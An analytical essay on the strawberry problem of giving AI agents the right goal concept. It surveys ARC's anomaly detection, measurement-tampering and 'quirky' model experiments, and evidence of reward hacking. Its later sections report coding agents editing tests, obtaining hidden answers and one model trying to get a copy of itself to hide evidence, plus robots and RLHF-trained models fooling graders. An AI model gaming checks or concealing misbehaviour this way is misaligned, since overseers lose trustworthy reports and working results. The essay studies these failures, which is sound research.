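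The best-known case of this sort is Donald Davidson's Swampman, from "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. Swampman walks away and behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson argues that it can't recognise his friends, since it has never met them, and that its words don't mean what his did. His argument is about thought and meaning, so it doesn't settle what counts as a fruit, but a strawberry that lightning made out of a log would also raise the question of whether a thing's history matters to what it is.

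The table shows how the views seem to apply:

| Object | Christiano's verdict | Underlying nature | Biological history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory imitation | no | no | no |
| Replica from a copying machine | no | yes | disputable |
| Replica made by lightning | no, by the same reasoning | yes | no |
| Fruit from a synthesised genome | no | yes | probably yes |
| Fruit picked by a robot | yes | yes | yes |
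| Fruit smashed and rebuilt | no, with the usual definition | yes, if the repair restores its structure | probably yes |

The copying machine is a difficult case for the historical view because Millikan's account of reproduction includes copying as well as breeding. Roughly, one thing reproduces another if its features would have been different had the original's been different. An atomic replica meets this condition, but so does the shape of a wax fruit cast from a real strawberry, so a historical theory needs another requirement to exclude the wax. The replica would meet a requirement to share the original's inner properties, but not a requirement to have grown on a plant. Christiano's test is closer to Millikan's view than to Putnam's, but it is stricter than both because it requires the usual history.

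A designer rarely needs to choose between these theories. Under all of them, the robot's strawberry counts as real and the laboratory imitation doesn't, so an agent can bring Sally an undisputed strawberry. The choice matters if the last strawberry plant has died and only disputed objects remain. It also matters for the strawberry duplication task, where the AI has to manufacture at least one of the two strawberries, and Christiano's ordinary test would reject a manufactured one. He thinks his approach could still define "identical down to the cellular level", but that doing so would be more complicated and less interesting.

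### Unusual routes and artificial exceptions

The agent might reject even the strawberry that the robot picks. If only people picked the fruit in the training examples, the normal explanation of how strawberries reach a camera includes human pickers and doesn't cover the robot. The strawberry then passes only if the refined test works. Without the refinement, the agent rejects real fruit that arrives by a new route, as an agent with a very narrow concept of a strawberry would.

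The designer could add the new route to the training examples. But Christiano points out that some unusual events may occur only in worlds with powerful AI systems, which could also deceive the labellers. The designer would then have no reliable labels for these examples.

The test could also reject everything, because any new strawberry has some feature that is extremely rare in the training examples, such as a weight of exactly 18.3072 grams. The designer can split the normal explanation into one part about strawberries of that weight and another about all the rest. If fewer than one training strawberry in a million had that weight, the second part still accounts for more than 99.9999% of the pattern. But that part doesn't cover the new strawberry, so the test flags it.

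This split is artificial because weight plays no role in how strawberries come to be red and sweet. Christiano suggests two ways to rule it out. If an explanation includes an assumption about weight but doesn't depend on it, perhaps it should count as covering strawberries of every weight. Or the designer could start with a single explanation and only allow parts to be removed from it. An explanation that doesn't involve weight has no part about 18.3072 grams to remove. Neither idea has a precise general form yet.

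The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* offers an analogy with ordinary training as a reason for optimism. A network in training can similarly memorise separate facts, such as that apples fall and that pears fall, or compress them into a theory. Trained networks often find general patterns, but this doesn't guarantee that a search for explanations would divide those explanations in the right places.

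### Can a method know when to stop?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a broader objection to extending a concept automatically from easy cases to hard ones. It assumes that people can label a set of easy cases without error. A reporter is conservative if it never outputs yes when the true answer is no, and helpful if it outputs yes for at least one case outside the easy set. The essay also supposes that some method can always find a reporter that is both conservative and helpful, provided the model already computes something close enough to the answer.

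Each time such a method correctly accepted a new case, the designer could add that case to the easy set and run the method again. As long as there were suitable models to read, the process could stop only when no cases remained, so a finite set of labelled strawberries would have led to a correct verdict on every possible object.

The essay treats this as a sign that no such method exists, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. In one of its examples, surgery turns a dog into its mirror image. All its organs look healthy, but its molecules are reversed too, so it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't reveal this difference. A mirror-image strawberry might look perfect to Sally but would be poor food.

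Commenters raised several objections:

- Repetition can't create information. If the original labels don't settle a case, labels derived from them can't settle it either. The reply was that the repeated steps might only work out what the original labels already implied, and that it is unclear how much they imply.
- No reporter can be completely certain. With a 1% chance of error in each round, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The reply proposed combining reporters trained on different sensors, but a commenter doubted that their errors would be independent.
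- Endless progress needn't reach the hard cases. A method for classifying essays could accept ever longer ones that differ only by extra spaces at the end. The reply conceded that the guarantee might have to cover some share of the remaining cases.
- The concept doesn't need an answer for every case. A reporter could call some cases ambiguous, and the agent could choose a plan with an unambiguous yes.

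The essay acknowledges that it has no formal impossibility result. It answers the point about ambiguity by arguing that a method needs information about human values to detect when it has gone too far. This seems too strong for Sally's errand. ARC's test would reject a mirror-image strawberry without any information about her digestion, because the normal explanation doesn't cover how the strawberry came about. The drawback is that a method that stops without information about what people value often stops too early. ARC's test would also reject the harmless mirror-image diamond, for example.

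### Experiments with tampered measurements

In 2023, two groups tested simpler ways of using a model's internal state to tell true from false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, introduced four sets of text problems in which several measurements can all indicate success even when the real outcome is a failure. Each set has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part that includes fake successes. The detectors' training data did not identify which successes in the untrusted part were fake.

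| Problem | Measurements | A fake success |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault, simulated in computer code | The code reports the contents' shine, hardness and name | Code removes the diamond and alters the reports |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions | The AI plans to forge the evidence |
| Rules for editing a text | Three properties of the edited text | Other rules add similar properties |
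| Correctness of a program | Results of test cases | A wrong program passes every test |

The wrong programs can be very simple. One was supposed to add two numbers but only doubled the first, yet it passed the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

The diamond problem had eight versions, each with 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted pieces of code. Of the untrusted pieces, 40% were real successes and 10% were fake ones. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements and then tried to separate the real successes from the fakes, mostly by reading the model's internal state. One technique uses cases where tampering probably occurred but didn't fool every measurement, such as when the hardness reading indicates a diamond but the name doesn't. The detector learns what the model's internal state looks like in these cases and searches for similar signs when all the measurements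 agree.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond problem, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. The technique based on failed tampering did best on the stories but was far from perfect, and it helped somewhat with the edited texts. Nothing beat the baselines on the programs. The researchers note that the edited texts and the programs contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, which may explain some of the difference. A workshop that makes wax strawberries might also leave evidence of failed tampering, such as a batch that looked right but smelled of paraffin.

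Nobody in these experiments trained an agent to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one because Borji's search easily evaded a detector once the search took that detector into account.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues studied models that give false answers in some situations while still representing the true ones. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

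The researchers then trained probes, simple formulas that read an answer from the model's internal activations, using only Alice's questions. On those questions the correct answer is also what the model will say, so a probe could have learned to read either one. On Bob's questions the two differ. Probes on the middle layers still mostly gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer.

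A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.79 when a probe trained on Alice's easiest questions was tested on Bob's hardest. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method recovered about 75% of the gap between two such probes, and 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training questions. A separate detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

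These results show that a network can retain a true answer that it doesn't output, and that easy examples can help find it. But the researchers had trained the models on the true answers, and people could check those answers. A good wax strawberry is a harder case because the designer may have no correct labels for it, and the agent's design or training may leave no simple formula for "real".

### Where the research stood in 2025 and 2026

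Later work on quirky models was less encouraging about detecting anomalies. Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried many kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought the methods might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

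Other researchers studied knowledge that a model conceals. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by an overlapping team, used models that act on a fact, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model complete it. These methods might get an agent to reveal that it had bought wax fruit, but they wouldn't help the designer find a concept of real fruit that the agent had no words for.

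Two papers from 2026 continued this work. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. Some earlier methods instead trained a separate program to interpret the model's activations. *MechELK* combines several ways of finding and testing internal representations, and reports that it identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. Neither method checks why a model expects to see a strawberry, which is the question in Christiano's test.

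Nobody could yet run that test on a large trained model. A researcher at ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that, by mid-2026, no one had turned this kind of anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was "mostly on the back burner". Some colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC was first trying to explain why models perform well at all. It had a method that estimates the average output of some simple networks from their weights more efficiently than running them on sample inputs. For trained networks, ARC planned to watch structure form during training, because it might be impossible to recover from the finished weights.

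## What trained systems have done

Nobody can yet read a trained system's goal from its weights, so most of the evidence comes from behaviour. Behaviour is informative when the system can pursue either the real object or something that passes for it, but not both. If it pursues the wrong one, the error may come from the sensors, the labeller's judgement or the recorded score.

### Early cases, 2017 to 2024

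The simulated robot hand that won approval for only seeming to grasp a ball dates from 2017. Its trainers used a method from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which was an early form of RLHF. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. If R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's total scores for two clips, it predicts:

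P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A lead of 2 points, for example, means an 88% chance. The method can teach behaviour that is hard to specify in code. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices made in less than an hour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera. The camera worked properly, but the human labellers misjudged the depth of the scene, so the robot only had to look to them as if it were grasping the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. They did not report how often the robot had done this.

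Christiano and colleagues had allowed for human error by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. That assumption lowers the 88% to 84%, but it doesn't account for misjudged depth, because people make the same mistake whenever the hand is in the right place. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of systematic error, although he had in mind an agent that understands people. This robot presumably didn't, but trial and error was enough to find the weak point.

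In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end, although the reward used in training was correct. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward expressed.

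A formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares the hypothesis that an agent is pursuing some reward with the hypothesis that it is following an arbitrary rule. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if the first hypothesis makes its behaviour more probable but it earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid world, an agent that headed for the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing some reward. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when its starting point changed. The definition therefore distinguishes an agent that can't find strawberries from one that competently brings something else. It is hard to apply to large systems because someone has to assign a prior probability to every possible goal.

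The CoinRun agent pursued something that had always accompanied the coin, much like the concept "comes from a strawberry farm", rather than the sensor, the labeller or the score. It may not have had a single goal. One part of its network chose actions, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were high at the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept running in all 114 cases where it got there.

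In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered, so it isn't clear that this was a mistake. In CoinRun, which had a clear right answer, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

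By 2024, researchers were testing whether RLHF could teach language models to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks and had people judge their answers. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the text and three minutes. In the second, it wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could run tests of their own. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, and measured how often people accepted the wrong answers:

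| Task and source of the reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

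Training hardly made the models' answers more accurate. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to spot. The models had trained on an automatic score, not with these evaluators, so what they learned from the score also worked on the evaluators' judgement.

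The question-answering half of the study now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the study's code had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the text at all, so it could reward a convincing argument but had no way to check the answer. Because the texts were cut short, the model being trained could often only guess.

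Chandna and colleagues restored the texts for one of the two reward models, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the score rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming models, whose instructions were also cut short in roughly a third of cases. They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect. For the strawberry problem, the corrected result suggests that a learner may well do the real task if it has the means and the labeller can check what it produces.

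### Coding agents that pass the tests

Most of the recent figures come from programming, where automatic tests take the place of the labeller. An agent that passes the tests without doing the task is pursuing the recorded score. In a 2025 report cited in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models had cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways, including by interfering with how their work was scored.

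Counting such cases is hard, because someone has to decide whether each success was genuine. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making the tasks impossible. They took programming problems with a written description and a set of tests, then changed the tests to contradict the description. A description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. They told the agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions.

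On problems from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one test had the wrong answer, and 54% of the time when the altered tests also contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

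These rates don't apply to everyday work, because an honest agent had no way to succeed in the tests. They were like sending an agent for a strawberry when every shop has sold out, so that it can only come back with nothing or with a wax one.

The models that Zhong and colleagues tested are now old, but the behaviour has continued. In June 2026, METR reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers that it wasn't meant to have.

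METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and works out how long a task the model can complete half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
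|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, but the model need not have cheated on most tasks to produce that gap. A few long tasks can have a large effect on the estimate, and excluding the cheating left no data for several of them. Still, the range shows how misleading a raw score can be. Someone who trusted the tests would have credited the model with work that takes a person more than six 40-hour weeks.

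*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same problem in larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a small data-reading tool to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that combine features as a real user would. Every leading agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests and lower on the hidden ones, and smaller models had the largest gaps. The paper treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. That seems premature, because an agent doing its best could also make mistakes that only the harder tests catch, which would explain why weaker models have larger gaps. *ImpossibleBench* doesn't have this ambiguity, since no honest mistake would pass its altered tests.

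### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A robot also needs feedback on whether it has succeeded, and researchers increasingly get this from a model that assesses the camera images. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of the mistakes such a model can make. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on. It gave only 2 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

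Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, show what happens when a robot trains on such verdicts. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A reward model called Robometer looked at eight frames of each attempt and estimated the probability of success. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same robot on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened. After training in simulation, they tested the results on a real robot arm:

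| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's verdict | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials. The two trained robots' wrong-drawer rates differed by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The simulation gave a similar result with 512 test situations for each trained robot. Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the true outcome raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6.

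A designer could easily miss this, because the success rate went up and Robometer looked accurate. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, Robometer scores the successful one higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieves very little, which makes them easy to recognise. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, the figure drops to about 54%, barely better than chance.

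Why would wrong-drawer attempts increase if Robometer doesn't prefer them? Luo and colleagues explain it with a standard formula for training that penalises large changes in behaviour:

new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. An outcome becomes more common if it scores well compared with the outcomes it can replace, even if something else scores better still. Suppose an agent on Sally's errand starts with the frequencies below, and β is 0.5:

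| Outcome | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real strawberry | 0.8 | 20% | 44% |
| Wax strawberry | 0.7 | 10% | 18% |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 70% | 38% |

The reward model ranks real fruit first, but wax still becomes nearly twice as common, because both kinds of strawberry replace attempts that bring nothing. With a much weaker penalty (β = 0.05), wax falls to about 6% and the agent nearly always brings real fruit. But if the reward model scored wax even slightly higher than fruit, weakening the penalty enough would make nearly every strawberry wax. Robometer came close to this on a second version of the drawer task, scoring the right drawer above the wrong one only 37% of the time.

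Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training. In another simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube rather than a decoy. They predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. The rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

Here the robot satisfied a labelling model, Robometer, by opening a real drawer that was the wrong one. The fix was to show Robometer a second version of each attempt, with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. In that version, an attempt that had moved only the upper drawer appeared to have achieved nothing. On the real arm, training with this fix gave a wrong-drawer rate of 10.8%, close to the rate for training on the true outcome. The method needs no human labels, but it does need the identity of each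 object, which a simulator supplies. For Sally's errand, it would need the information that the wax fruit isn't the strawberry she asked for.

### Flawed tests and the aim of passing them

None of this shows that the robots wanted to please whoever was judging them. Training on the true outcome left the drawer robot's wrong-drawer rate almost unchanged, so the increase came from the labels. Robometer also did not choose the robot's movements during the trials on the real arm. The robot opened the wrong drawer because training had made that behaviour more common, and nothing suggests that it represented a judge. In a similar control, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct, and those models misled people far less often.

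Language models are harder to interpret because they can read what the user asked for. Their cheating varies a great deal with the wording of the instructions and with what else they are able to do. Zhong and colleagues measured both effects, using impossible tasks whose tests contradicted each other:

| Change | Model and type of problem | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
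| Stricter instructions | o3, short problems | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and alert a person | GPT-5, real software projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and alert a person | o3, real software projects | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the model to "pass all tests", so a model that cheated had arguably done part of what the user asked. That can't fully explain the cheating, because the rates stayed above 85% when the researchers removed those words. The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain any test that contradicted the description. If the model had a fixed goal of passing tests, a few sentences would be unlikely to reduce its cheating rate from 92% to 1%, unless it also expected to do worse if it disobeyed. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat.

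A model that uses the option to stop has noticed that something is wrong with the test, so at least some of the cheating wasn't due to confusion about what the user wanted. This is like an agent that kept bringing Sally wax fruit until someone gave it a way to tell her that the shop was sold out. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Strict instructions reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. On real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under strict instructions and 66% under looser ones. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable problems. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance, though some models still found ways to cheat without editing the tests. Repeated attempts with feedback raised the average success rate on solvable problems from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on impossible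 ones from 33% to 38%.

Measuring these rates on tasks that aren't impossible by design also requires someone to notice the cheating. Zhong and colleagues had language models monitor records of successful cheating. The models caught 86–89% of cases on short problems but only 42–65% on real software projects.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. However, the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw the model reason about how it was being evaluated. There is no evidence that the robot hand or the CoinRun agents could do this. METR says it could become more worried if later models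 appear to cheat much less, because they may only have learned to avoid detection.

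## Understanding a concept and pursuing it

The coding agents cheated much less once they could stop and alert someone, so many of those that cheated probably knew what the user wanted. A language model sent to get a strawberry would also know that a plastic one doesn't count. So perhaps the designer can now just say "strawberry" instead of conveying the concept through labelled examples.

One commenter in the debate about diamonds made this argument using the example of GPT-4, which could define diamond as a form of carbon with a particular crystal structure. The commenter concluded that an AI containing a language model would have little trouble understanding what "diamond" means, and that the only remaining problem would be giving it the goal.

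### Asking the model

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a careful version of the argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He distinguished an AI that understands what people value, but might lie or stay silent, from a function that people can consult about those values. Barnett thought GPT-4 answered questions about which outcomes are good nearly as reliably as an average person. It also generally did what he meant instead of what he literally asked.

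He concludes that specifying human values is easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that MIRI expected AI systems to be unable to understand them.

Judging whether Sally would accept something as a real strawberry is much easier than judging which outcomes are good. So if Barnett is right about values, a designer can get a usable goal concept for strawberries by asking a model, without writing a rule or collecting labels.

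To argue that average human judgement is good enough, Barnett cites Yudkowsky's story of a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does so in a way the wisher would hate. The wish leaves out judgements that the wisher's own brain would make, so a function that reproduces those judgements should meet the story's standard. For strawberries, human judgement is good enough if the model receives a true description of the object. If it receives only a photograph, it may mistake a good wax fruit for a real one as easily as Sally does.

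By 2025, a defender of Barnett's view could cite what models did as well as how they answered questions. Strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems. They helped much less on real software projects, so clear wording isn't always enough.

Those failures don't refute Barnett's main claim if the model knew it was cheating. It would count against his claim if leading models often brought plastic because they misunderstood a plain request for a real strawberry. In 2023 he offered to bet that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

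### What MIRI's researchers had predicted

The usual reply is that the hard part was always getting an AI to care. In 2013, Rob Bensinger, one of the MIRI researchers Barnett discusses, described a genie that knows what a wish means but doesn't care. He argued that a superintelligent AI might understand its programmers perfectly and still pursue whatever goal they had given it earlier. The programmers would have to write that goal into a much less capable "seed" AI, which would then improve itself, so they couldn't ask the finished superintelligence how to write the seed.

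Barnett points out that this genie cares a great deal about the goal in its code, so it isn't disobedient, but the code doesn't match what the programmers meant. Bensinger was therefore warning about bad specifications as well as missing motivation. He also thought the seed might not understand language well enough for its programmers to tell it what to want.

Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would command language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 did before it could match people at general science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to someone who wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

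Soares had also discussed both difficulties earlier. In 2016, he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a good way to learn the objective and making sure the system's search for actions was correctly connected to it.

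But MIRI's researchers distinguished between knowing and caring before language models appeared. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes says designers must build a system to pursue the intended goals, not just to work them out.

The 2016 Arbital pages partly support Barnett. Arbital lists the strawberry problem under the "value identification problem", and Yudkowsky treats communicating the concept as an open question. He asks, for example, how an AI that has seen only webcam images of healthy patients could acquire a goal about the patients themselves. A language model already has a concept of patients, and its user can say that the goal concerns the patients, not the images. Words can also distinguish "strawberry" from some of the rival concepts Yudkowsky lists, such as "objects which come from strawberry farms".

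However, these pages are about giving an AI a concept as its goal, and a model can answer questions about strawberries without pursuing them. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* is better evidence for MIRI's side, because it describes the problem as difficult and open even though the goal is precisely defined, so the difficulty there doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

MIRI's researchers therefore predicted trouble with both specifying a goal and getting an AI to pursue it. Language models have made specification much easier, but their answers to questions are weak evidence about what a more capable agent would pursue. It would count against MIRI's remaining worry if an agent could easily deceive its users, had something to gain from it, and still did what they meant.

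A commenter proposed an easier test, in which a robot built between 2024 and 2029 cleans a room as its owner intends, breaks no vases and lets people switch it off. The commenter would count success as solving a substantial part of the problem, but doubted that everyone would agree.

### Optimising a verdict

Suppose the designer has a model that reliably classifies strawberries. Barnett mentions that one could, hypothetically, connect a function that scores outcomes to a general-purpose maximiser. That would produce an agent that optimises the classifier's verdict, which may not be the same as an agent that wants strawberries:

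- A classifier labels objects and takes no action.
- A verdict-optimiser searches for whatever the classifier will score highest.
- An agent that wants strawberries uses its judgement of what a strawberry is to get one, but doesn't pursue a high score for its own sake.

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* argues that only an agent that optimises for a classifier's verdict has a reason to look for inputs that fool the classifier. Turner illustrates this with two motives a mother could give her son. "Evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while "value-child" wants to work hard and behave well.

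Both versions of the boy start by studying. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher. Later he finds that if he writes strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for this trick, because it has nothing to do with working hard.

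Unlike an agent that uses a delusion box, evaluation-child doesn't have to tamper with anything. The grader could be a formula in the agent's own planning system, or a prediction of what Albert Einstein would have said about the plan. Turner doesn't object to grading an agent during training, because rewards can change how an agent makes decisions without making it want rewards.

A wider search makes the problem worse. If several plans are equally good but the grader's estimates contain random errors, the plan with the highest estimate will usually be one that the grader overrates. This is called the optimiser's curse. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the grader overrates the top-rated plan by about 1.5 on average with 10 plans, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million. A deliberate search for the grader's weaknesses could find much larger errors. Turner is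 about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent as intelligent as the one it grades.

He thinks real values work differently. In his shard theory, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, or a "shard". Someone who values sweets might reach for them when hungry, plan trips to the sweet shop and salivate at the word. They would still value sweets if they stopped salivating. Such a value doesn't have to rate every conceivable object correctly, because the person isn't searching for the object that would activate it most strongly.

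Critics replied that Turner was comparing a flawed grader with a correctly instilled value. They said the mother might also fail to give her son exactly the motive she intended, and a very capable agent would then pursue a slightly wrong value. Turner answered that an agent that only wants high ratings doesn't want diamonds, even if its grader bases those ratings on diamonds. A critic objected that if everything went to plan, the grader would be perfect and impossible to fool.

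### A planner that overrates a wax fruit

Suppose a planner is choosing between two objects. Its classifier gives each a score from 0 to 1, and its world-model predicts what each is made of:

| Object | World-model's prediction | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry from the supermarket | Fruit | 0.97 |
| Specially moulded object | Wax | 0.999 |

A verdict-optimiser chooses the wax. It knows what the object is made of, but only the score affects its choice.

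An agent that wants strawberries will probably never think of making the wax object. Finding that design would require a search for shapes and surfaces that the classifier overrates, and the agent has no use for such a search. Turner argues that an agent able to think about its own thinking would also predict that the search was likely to end in a fake, so it would spend the time working out which supermarket has strawberries.

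The agent might still come across the wax object, perhaps because a manufacturer designed it to fool buyers. If the agent had only the classifier's score, it could make an honest mistake, which Turner accepts. If it also had the world-model's prediction, its choice would depend on what it valued. An agent that valued fruit would reject the wax despite its score of 0.999. An agent whose motive responded only to the score would accept the wax, even though it hadn't sought it out.

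Turner's distinction is less helpful if the agent's concept of a strawberry is wrong. Suppose the concept includes laboratory imitations, and the agent sincerely wants whatever the concept covers. The agent wouldn't see an imitation as a trick, so it would have no reason to avoid one. The distinction protects Sally from errors that the agent can recognise, but the designer still has to give the agent the right concept.

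One way to test Turner's view would be to give an agent more time to plan but no new information about the objects. A verdict-optimiser should bring more fakes as it finds more flaws in its classifier, while an agent that wants strawberries should not bring more fakes. It would count against Turner's view if agents that had learned to fetch real fruit, and weren't trying to satisfy a grader, chose objects they knew to be wax more often when given more time to plan.

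### Turner's diamond story

How would a designer make an agent that values the object itself? Turner's diamond story uses fairly ordinary training methods:

1. A large network learns about the world from many kinds of data, including a good deal about diamonds, and so acquires the concept before it receives any reward.
2. It learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
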